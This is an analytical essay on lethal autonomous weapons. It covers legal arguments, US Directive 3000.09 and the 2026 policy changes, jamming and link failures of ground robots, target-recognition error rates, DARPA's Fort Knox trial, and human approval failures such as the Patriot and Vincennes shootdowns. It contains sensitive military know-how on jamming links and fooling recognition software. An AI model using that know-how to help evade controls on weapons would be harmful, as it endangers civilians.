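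Software mistakes can also spread further than human ones. A soldier who panics endangers the people at one checkpoint. If an update makes robots mistake ambulances for troop carriers, every robot that has the update may make the same mistake on the same day. But engineers can correct all the robots at once, while an army has to train each new soldier from the beginning.

### The lawyers' defence

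Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, gave a detailed legal defence in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They separate the legality of a weapon from the legality of using it in a particular place. A weapon is illegal in itself if nobody can aim it at a military target, if nobody can limit its effects, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. They argue that none of this is true of autonomous weapons in general. Even a robot that couldn't tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful where there are no civilians, such as a remote desert or parts of the open sea.

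In other places, Schmitt and Thurnher argue, the commander has to decide whether this weapon can attack lawfully under the conditions there. Armed forces already have standard methods for estimating how many civilians an attack is likely to harm. People could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target in advance, and the machine would not fire if its estimate was higher. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a target's military value changes during a battle, so people would need to keep these limits up to date. The commander would also have to choose whichever option could achieve the same result with the least civilian harm, which would sometimes be a soldier and might sometimes be the robot.

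Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning is a strong reply to the claim that the law already forbids every autonomous weapon, but it is less reassuring about weapons that stay out for long. Suppose that at 4:00 a bridge is the enemy's only way to bring up tanks, and the commander sets a high limit on civilian harm. By 5:00 the tanks have crossed somewhere else and the bridge hardly matters. If the commander can't reach the robot, it may still attack under the old limit. The same could happen with a submarine over weeks. So if we accept their reasoning, we should also want limits on how long and how far a weapon can operate without new instructions.

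The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman focus on whether a ban would work. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argue that autonomy will arrive gradually. Software first steers the vehicle, then tracks targets, then recommends one, while the operator does less at each stage, so there is no obvious point at which a treaty could forbid the next step. They also think a ban might block technology that protects civilians, while the governments most likely to misuse the technology would not join or would cheat. They would rather have governments such as the United States develop public standards and check each weapon against existing law as the technology changes.

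Some critics worry that nobody will be to blame for deaths these machines cause. Anderson and Waxman reply that criminal trials of individuals are only one way to enforce the law, and that the state remains responsible. This is true, but it may not satisfy Sparrow, who objected that an army should be able to name a person who is responsible for each death.

The argument about gradual change is weaker than it looks. Eyesight also deteriorates gradually, but governments still set a standard for drivers. Somebody has to choose where the line goes, and some cases just on either side of it will be very similar, but the line can still prevent a lot of harm. The Pentagon draws such a line between weapons whose operators pick the targets and weapons that pick their own. Anderson and Waxman's alternative also depends on governments writing good rules for themselves and following them, and the American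 rules are the best-known attempt to do this.

### Appropriate levels of human judgement

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The last version known to be in force is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), though the text may have changed since the summer of 2026. Its central rule requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

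The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American officials called it a flexible term in a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that they take appropriate care and follow the law of war, even if they don't control the weapon manually.

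The directive also requires the armed forces to test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more instructions. Operators need training, a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers must also minimise failures, which under the directive means reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

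None of this means a person must approve every shot. The directive contains a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which would be pointless if it prohibited them. Work complains that some readers still take it to require a person in or on the loop throughout an attack.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chose the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If the commander's drones had spotted one column of eleven tanks and the six robots attacked that column, the robots would be semi-autonomous, even if nobody chose which tank each robot hit. If they had orders to attack any tanks in the valley, they would be autonomous.

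### Which weapons need senior approval

A new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials both before formal development and before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

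Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** that have no autonomous mode.
- **Supervised defences of people:** weapons that attack only equipment, such as missiles, to protect a base or vehicle with people in it from sudden or very large attacks.
- **Supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels**, again only against equipment.
- **Weapons that neither kill nor use physical force**, such as jammers, when armed forces use them against equipment.

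The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Work describes CAPTOR, an American naval mine of 1979 that sat on the seabed, listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at them. The directive would not cover CAPTOR because it was a mine, even though it did much the same job as a small uncrewed submarine lying in wait.

| Weapon | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
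|---|---|
| Robot whose operator fires its gun by radio | No senior review |
| Six robots sent after one particular column of tanks | No senior review |
| Six robots sent to attack any tanks in a valley | Senior review |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, with its crew watching | No senior review |
| Supervised gun on a crewless tank that shoots down drones | No senior review |
| Submarine that may sink warships while out of contact | Senior review |
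| Naval mine | Not covered |

The exemption is broader for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles than for weapons that protect people, which are exempt only when responding to sudden or very large attacks. A crewed enemy tank is equipment, so a supervised crewless tank that shot at one in self-defence might qualify, even though it would be killing people to save a machine. An uncrewed submarine that is out of contact would not qualify, because nobody is supervising it.

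The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver and, until the end of 2029, to send it a yearly report on approved autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public learns much less. Senior officials have not even confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

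### The seven principles of 2021

Work thought the earlier version of the directive had too little to say about what commanders should do with a weapon once they had it. He proposed seven principles in a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington:

1. A human chain of command directs every use of the weapon and sets its objectives, rules and limits.
2. Only people may begin a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and this includes activating an autonomous weapon.
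3. People remain responsible for obeying the law of war and can't hand that responsibility to a machine.
4. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are there.
5. After a person has begun the attack, the weapon may finish it alone within authorised limits, including limits on area and time.
6. Approval or supervision of each step is optional and depends on the situation.
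7. Commanders must act if they learn that a weapon is misbehaving, and must investigate any unintended attack on civilians.

The requirement to know enough about the surroundings is the strictest of these. Armed forces would find it hard to meet if they sent robots to roam a whole province for a month, since nobody could know who would be there in the third week. But Work gives no maximum area or time, and the armed forces that want to use the weapon would judge how much knowledge is enough. Unlike the Red Cross, he doesn't rule out weapons that target people.

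Work's principles also suit short attacks much better than long patrols, because commanders can act on evidence of misbehaviour only if they receive it. If a submarine sinks a fishing boat while out of contact, its commander may not hear about it until weeks later, and by then the submarine could have sunk several more.

### The order to update the directive

Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, dates the signing to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. It remains unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update and what it contains. On 13 August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War (a name the Defense Department now also uses) still listed the January 2023 version in *DoW Issuances*, its official list of directives.

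The memorandum gave only general instructions for the update. The new directive was to ensure that autonomous systems operate within the chain of command, and to fit a policy of faster adoption and fewer barriers. The same policy requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. The Pentagon could have relaxed the senior review or made it stricter, depending on which of these goals it emphasised.

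The memorandum also orders the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. According to NDTV, the AI company Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon because it insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The government has a good reason not to let a company switch off a weapon during a war, but this also leaves the Pentagon to set nearly all of its own limits.

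CSIS wants the update to cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the weapon that delivers the explosive. It argues that such software is a weapon system in its own right. Under the 2023 definitions, a missile can be semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, even if the operator took the top item from a list that software produced. Reviewing the software too would cover the step where much of the choice now happens. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update of the definitions.

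### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine, which explains how American forces decide what to attack. It approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported on it in June. According to a new chapter, humans are currently in the loop, meaning that they initiate actions. The chapter describes an expected move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put humans on the loop instead. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

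These repeat the arguments about speed and the enemy, and the doctrine has the same difficulty with them. They might justify automatic defence against missiles, but the chapter covers targeting in general, much of which involves buildings and other targets that stay in place long enough for someone to check them.

The doctrine also warns the armed forces against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says that AI in targeting requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

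When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. The official didn't explain which decisions are critical. If the critical decision is sending out the weapon, a human could be in the loop and still have no say in the shots that follow.

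The statement makes a promise only about AI, so it is also compatible with automatic guns whose software doesn't count as AI. When the Pentagon last revised its directive, an official said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The Phalanx gun was choosing targets decades before the present AI technology existed.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

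On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is still a plan, though the headline of The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* suggests that it already exists. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon has approved the command's mission, citing a memo of 30 November that the reporter obtained. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October.

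Whether Congress must approve the command is disputed. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation by law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law and then notify Congress, but the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate would also have to confirm the commander. The November memo says that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

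The command's mission is to help the armed forces build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. Many of those could be remotely operated, so despite its name, the command has little to do with who decides to fire. It matters more to whether vehicles carry crews. On 1 October the acting secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, ordered the service to speed up several kinds of autonomous system, including combat vehicles and machines that breach obstacles, so that units receive them by fiscal year 2028. The Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle only last year, so the order suggests renewed interest in armed ground robots, though probably cheaper ones.

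The limits on robots will be harder to keep as their number grows. Three senior officials can study a few new weapons a year carefully, but they would struggle with dozens of cheap designs whose software changes every month. Reviewing each important change will slow the programme that Hegseth wants to accelerate.

### Whether the Pentagon keeps to its limits

There is some evidence about how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance on AI, though not about Directive 3000.09 itself. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI, including oversight and continuous monitoring. Congressional auditors at the GAO asked ten officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ reported the results in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the teams had taken at least some first steps, but four officials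 said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after the armed forces began using it.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also only guidance, while the directive requires a monitoring system before an autonomous weapon enters service. Still, the results are a poor sign for an approach that relies on the Pentagon to supervise itself. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

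The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of the limits into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill from June that would legally require both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review. Autonomous weapons would have to record how they selected targets, allow supervision and give people a way to intervene. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, which could eventually help test Arkin's claim.

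The bill would be stricter than the directive, which leaves supervision optional. It might rule out an uncrewed submarine that attacks while out of contact, depending on whether it requires only that a weapon can be supervised or that a person can reach the weapon during the attack. But the bill becomes law only if the full Congress passes it, and the same committee urges the Pentagon to make full use of these weapons. The bill would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check them, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

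## Whether the control link holds and machines can recognise targets

A person can approve each strike only while connected to the vehicle. An army that lets the vehicle choose its own targets has to trust its software to distinguish a tank from a school bus. The dispute over firing decisions therefore depends partly on whether the link holds and whether the software can recognise targets, both of which vary with where the vehicle is.

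Maintaining a control link is much easier on land than under water. Most of Ukraine's ground robots need an operator to steer them, and they complete thousands of missions a month, so the links must often hold. But a count of completed missions doesn't show how many other missions ended because the link failed.

### Jamming and terrain

An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequency, strong enough that the robot's receiver can't pick out the commands. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer is more effective when it is closer to the receiver. If a robot is 10 kilometres from its operator and 2 kilometres from a jammer, and both transmit equally strongly, the noise arrives 25 times as strong as the commands. This ratio increases as the robot approaches the enemy, so an armed robot is most likely to lose its link where its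 operator most needs to decide whether to fire.

Engineers can make a radio link harder to jam by switching it between channels in a secret order. If there are 100 channels, the enemy has to spread the jammer's power across all of them or guess which comes next. The enemy can use a more powerful jammer, but a powerful transmitter is easy to find and attack.

Hills, woods and buildings also block signals, because the frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines. Over perfectly smooth ground, the greatest distance in kilometres between two antennas with a clear path is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. An operator with a 10-metre mast could reach a robot with a 1-metre antenna up to 17 kilometres away, and an aircraft flying at 100 metres up to 54 kilometres away. Real ground shortens the robot's range far more than the aircraft's. This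 may partly explain why the Russian Uran-9's control range shrank so much among low buildings in Syria.

*The Evolution of Ground Drones* (Hill, 2026) reports that the first ground robots of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade had both problems. They also had no cameras, so the operator steered by watching video from an aerial drone overhead. An aerial drone can also relay the radio signal over a hill, but the robot then loses its link if the enemy shoots the drone down or the drone's battery runs out.

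### Satellite links

A satellite link avoids hills because the signal comes from above. Mobile terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, have contributed to Ukraine's success with ground robots, according to an article based on Ukrainian reporting (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Starlink*, 2026).

Ukrainian drone crews long considered Starlink largely immune to jamming, but this year Russia has deployed against it a jammer called Volna Kupol Garant. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, says the system fills six trailers and can disrupt the connection over up to 20 square kilometres by beaming interference at the satellites, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications*.

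If that area is a circle, it is about five kilometres across. An aircraft flying at 150 kilometres an hour would cross it in two minutes, while a robot moving at 6 kilometres an hour would take about 50 minutes. Jamming that has little effect on an aircraft could therefore leave a ground vehicle without orders for most of an hour.

There seem to be few of these jammers so far. Beskrestnov knew of about ten, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia încearcă să bruieze sistemul Starlink al lui Elon Musk*, which relays a Reuters report. One Ukrainian regiment had helped strike two, one of them just hours after its discovery. A crew commander said Starlink drones flew without trouble as soon as the jammer was gone.

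The company that provides the link can also cut it. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that on the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's military terminals without warning, at the White House's request. Connections dropped on vehicles moving faster than a limit that varied from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour. A Ukrainian specialist quoted in the article suspected political pressure but didn't rule out a software fault. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some drone missions, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026), and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that SpaceX lifted the restrictions a week later. Ground robots are too slow for such a limit to affect them, but SpaceX could turn off their terminals too.

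### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic cable carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* describes aerial drones that trail a cable thinner than fishing line for more than 30 kilometres, and one Ukrainian model that reaches about 40. Fibre-optic models have risen from about 20 percent to 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*.

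Cable suits ground robots less well than aerial drones. RAND notes that blasts, shrapnel or rough terrain can sever it, and a robot's cable lies on the ground, where other vehicles may drive over it. A supply robot also has to come back, whereas an aerial attack drone makes only one trip and can abandon its cable. Unless the robot drags the cable behind it, it has to keep unwinding more on the way back, so a 20-kilometre spool would limit it to destinations within 10 kilometres.

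The Ratel H, a ground robot from the Ukrainian company Ratel Robotics, can carry up to four fibre-optic drones to the front and launch them there, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina testează roboți tereștri capabili să lanseze drone pe fibră optică*. The enemy can't jam the connection between the robot and its drones, but the operators, who stay much further back, still need a connection to the robot.

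### What a vehicle does without its link

An army has to decide in advance what a vehicle will do if it loses contact. The simplest choice is to stop, which works well when the interruption is short. Most of the Uran-9's interruptions in Syria lasted no more than a minute, and a vehicle could often wait that long. But a vehicle that stands still near the front for an hour or more is an easy target, and the enemy might even tow it away along with its gun and radio. If every robot stops when it loses its link, the enemy can also halt an attack simply by jamming.

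A vehicle that loses its link could drive home instead of stopping. The Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid is developing this for its robots, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site summarising a BBC report. The robot has to find its way back, though satellite navigation may also be jammed, and any ammunition or food it was carrying doesn't arrive. If it is carrying a wounded soldier, however, going home is clearly better than stopping. When a hill has blocked the signal, the robot may only need to back up until the link returns.

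A third possibility is for a robot that loses its link to continue with its weapon locked. This suits scouts and supply robots, which can do most of their work without firing. The Ukrainian robot that drove itself along a scanned route shows that this can work on known ground. People were still following that trip, though, and Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, says the software freed them to watch for mines and Russian drones. Without a link, nobody would be watching, so the robot might hit a mine or run someone over, and it couldn't shoot back if attacked.

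The last choice is to let the vehicle fire under its earlier orders. DevDroid's long-term plans include a robot that drives to a chosen place, fires if enemy soldiers advance, and returns after a set time. This would be an autonomous weapon. If an army allowed it to fire by itself only when the link failed, the enemy could end human control at any time by switching on a jammer. The Pentagon anticipated this in the 2012 version of its Directive 3000.09, which said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost contact must not attack anything an operator hadn't already selected.

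When a robot holds its fire, the army usually loses only a target or the machine, but the harm is much greater if soldiers depend on the robot. If Russia had jammed the machine gun that reportedly held a Ukrainian position for 45 days, and then attacked while the gun held its fire, the attackers might have reached the soldiers behind it. This is the best case for letting a robot fire without a link, but the link to such a gun is fairly easy to protect. Its operators were well within reach of a cable, and a stationary robot doesn't drag or run over its own cable. Shellfire could still cut the cable, so an army might lay a second one or keep a radio in reserve.

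### DARPA's trial at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026 DARPA sent four driverless vehicles to look for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked for the trial to learn whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of American troops. The vehicles came from RACER, a programme that develops software for off-road driving.

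OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* gives a detailed account, based on an article by the US Army. The trial went roughly as follows:

1. The operator received a simulated warning of a threat, taken from satellite images, and assigned the mission to the team of robots.
2. One vehicle, with a drone in a closed box, drove up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up it detected a possible target and stopped for orders.
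3. Two more vehicles moved forward to cover it.
4. After the operator approved the shot, a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away.
5. The fourth vehicle came forward as the first reached the top of the hill.

Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said the robots' movement and detection were autonomous, "but they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

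Separating movement from firing in this way also makes the link problem easier. An operator steering a vehicle by hand needs continuous video, which might take 2 megabits a second. In the trial, each detection reached the operator as a small cropped picture, and a 50-kilobyte picture holds only as much data as a fifth of a second of that video. A vehicle that drives itself can be out of contact for most of its journey, as long as it can send a picture and receive an answer when it finds something. That weakens the argument that poor communications force an army to let its robots fire by themselves, at least when there is time to wait for the operator's answer.

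It also reduces the number of operators. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) quotes two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, who say a brigade can't use robots in large numbers if each needs a soldier to control it continuously. The article also describes a two-week Army Research Laboratory simulation in which 13 soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and several aircraft against an enemy controlled by people. The soldiers said their workload stayed about the same as missions became more complex. But in another study the laboratory listed communications and soldiers' trust in robots among the problems that need more research.

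At Fort Knox the software still influenced the firing decision, because it selected the pictures the operator saw. An operator can reject a picture of a tractor but gets no picture of an enemy vehicle the software misses. A tightly cropped image of a tank may also leave out the house next door.

The trial is weak evidence of how the vehicles would perform in a war. The organisers picked the ground and the targets, about two dozen military and government visitors were watching, and the rocket was simulated. OKDIARIO does not mention jamming, decoys or civilians, and it reports that no data on hits, misses or response times have been published.

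One successful run also doesn't show that a system is reliable, because a system that works only one time in 20 could succeed on its first try. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a hundred runs, testers would need about 300 successes in a row, in conditions like those the army plans to use it in. DARPA plans another trial in December with soldiers, who may try things that the engineers didn't expect.

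The evidence on driving is somewhat better. DARPA says soldiers have used RACER in a live exercise against an opposing force, and that it reduces the need for GPS and pre-planned routes. A sergeant said it was working very well. But a vehicle that drives well can still misidentify targets, for example by mistaking a tractor for a tank.

### Why the place matters as much as the software

In an example with invented numbers, software correctly identifies 95 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. Ten military vehicles might be on a busy road with 990 civilian ones, or in a wood behind the front with only ten civilian ones.

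| | Busy road | Wood behind the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 990 | 10 |
| Military vehicles correctly identified | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles identified as military | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of identifications that are correct | 32% | 98% |

When the same software identifies a vehicle as military, it is right about a third of the time on the road and nearly always in the wood. If it could fire by itself on the road, it would attack about two civilian vehicles for every military one.

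In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of identifications that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, false alarms outnumber correct identifications. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent would increase the correct share on the road only from 32 to 34 percent. For the software to do as well on the road as in the wood, its false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, from 2 percent to about 0.02 percent. The commander could get the same accuracy without better software by sending the robots to the wood.

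The number of mistakes depends on time as well as place. If the road carries 990 new civilian vehicles every day, the software will wrongly identify about 20 a day and nearly 600 in a month. A valley that is almost empty at 4:00 a.m. may be full of commuters by 8:00. Limits on area and duration therefore reduce the number of mistakes, which supports the Red Cross's case for them. The arithmetic also supports Schmitt and Thurnher's claim that fairly poor software could be lawful in an empty desert.

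People make false identifications too, and the same formula applies to them. But a soldier may know that the school bus comes by at half past seven, or notice that the supposed troop carrier has stopped to let children off. Designers would have to supply that kind of knowledge to software that identifies vehicles by their shape.

The enemy can also raise error rates by disguising military targets. According to HotNews.ro, Russian forces have hidden fuel and other supplies in civilian vehicles to protect them from Ukrainian drones. Software might recognise every tanker lorry and still be unable to determine whose fuel it carries. If an army responds by adding civilian-looking lorries to its list of targets, the false-alarm rate could rise steeply.

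### What tests of recognition have found

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that its software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow, while soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. An army that had tested the software only in summer wouldn't know how accurate it is in snow, though a human's accuracy may fall in snow too.

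An American general, Daniel Simpson, described a worse failure in 2021. Engineers had trained an experimental Air Force program on images of a missile seen at a slant, then tested it on images taken from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 percent. This kind of mistake is especially dangerous because designers often want a weapon to fire only when its software reports high confidence, and that rule gives little protection if the confidence score is wrong.

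People can also fool software on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes a DARPA test in which engineers trained a detector on Marines walking, then asked eight Marines to approach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, one dressed as a fir tree, and all eight succeeded. A human guard would have noticed the box. Engineers can counter each trick once they know about it, but the enemy is likely to use the next one in battle before they do.

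Image recognition has improved since these tests, so they don't show how accurate today's software is. They also mostly measure how often software detects its targets. On a busy road the false-alarm rate matters most, and none of these three results includes it.

Newer work aims at machines that can recognise targets without a link. In August 2026, the Army Research Laboratory demonstrated software that detects and tracks targets without an internet connection, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. Jamming can't interrupt image processing done aboard the vehicle, but RAND notes that the computing power a robot needs to find its own way makes the robot more expensive and complex. Recognition software would require more computing power still.

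Ukrainian units don't yet trust software with the final decision. In March 2026, DroneXL reported that an operator had to authorise every shot by the country's armed ground robots, and called this a deliberate ethical choice, not a technical limit. But in the same article, an officer of the 33rd Brigade gave a largely technical reason, saying that robots can pick the wrong person or attack a civilian. If that is the main objection, better software could weaken it. People who agree with Asaro would object even if the software made no mistakes.

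Recognising people is harder than recognising vehicles, because a wounded man may be curled up in a ditch or half covered by a blanket. Good results on tanks are therefore not evidence that software can recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. Surrenders are also a small share of what a robot's camera will record, so software could be very accurate overall and still miss most of them.

An army would therefore have to test separately whether the software recognises surrender. By the same arithmetic as for the Fort Knox vehicles, it would need about 300 staged surrenders without a miss to be reasonably sure that the software overlooked fewer than one in a hundred. It would need to repeat the test in smoke, snow and darkness, with people in different uniforms.

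## Whether a person who approves a strike really decides

An army that doubts whether its software can recognise a surrender may have an operator approve each shot. But an operator at a screen may not get the chance to do any of the things that Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, gives as reasons for having a person in the loop: decide what matters most, judge the purpose of an attack, keep control when the stakes are high and improvise. Supporters and opponents of the approval rule nonetheless both tend to assume that the operator adds human judgement.

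### What a real decision needs

Approval adds judgement only if the operator sometimes withholds it, and does so more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a similar definition: people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. For a strike, this requires at least four things:

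- **Time** to look at the target and what is around it.
- **Information from somewhere other than the machine**, such as a second camera or a call to a nearby unit, to show what a cropped picture like those at Fort Knox leaves out.
- **Training** that includes the machine's mistakes, so that the operator knows what a wrong request looks like.
- **Freedom to refuse or wait**, without punishment if the target gets away.

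Supporters of meaningful human control ask for much the same things, but merely requiring someone to approve each shot guarantees none of them. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, including some about the operator's training and judgement. They wanted the Pentagon to turn these questions into testable contract requirements.

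Without these conditions, operators may accept a machine's advice with too little checking, which is known as automation bias. They can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The fullest insider account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, with a person in the loop, or an automatic mode, with a person only on the loop.

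Early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to work through each step. Hawley says the Army then became complacent, relied on the automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience.

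In 2003 the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so they couldn't fire until someone made them ready. Then electromagnetic interference made a false missile appear on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. Since the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching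 for the false missile, the interceptor found the F-18.

Commanders had deliberately put a person between the software and the launch, but that person either didn't know or forgot that the order would start an attack. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He has some stake in blaming the Army, because he had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But he reports that a specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

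The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This gave the final decision to someone with a wider view, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. The Army also began to teach crews how to question the system's classifications, although by 2017 it had not made their training much longer.

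### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake in July 1988, when the cruiser shot down Iran Air flight 655. The data in the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. Crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military signal. The captain fired less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft.

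*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives this as a case of people rejecting correct output from a machine. The case counts against the idea that operators always trust machines too much, and supports Work's belief that better software could prevent such deaths. Telling the crew to be more sceptical of their computers would probably not have helped.

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that blame can also lie with decisions made years earlier, when contractors develop software with little input from the people who will use it. His cases include the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, though he accepts that human error played a part. On the Vincennes, sailors had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An upward arrow on the display might have prevented the shootdown, which killed 290 people.

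The captain of the USS Sides, an American frigate nearby, later wrote that he had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. So a person could reach the right answer that morning, and the Vincennes could have asked for a second opinion by radio. Fear also mattered, because the crew of the Vincennes thought a fighter was about to attack them. Remote operation would remove that fear, but not the overload or the confusing display.

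### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents like these are rare, and too much happens at once in each one to isolate a cause. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, but their participants have usually never operated a weapon.

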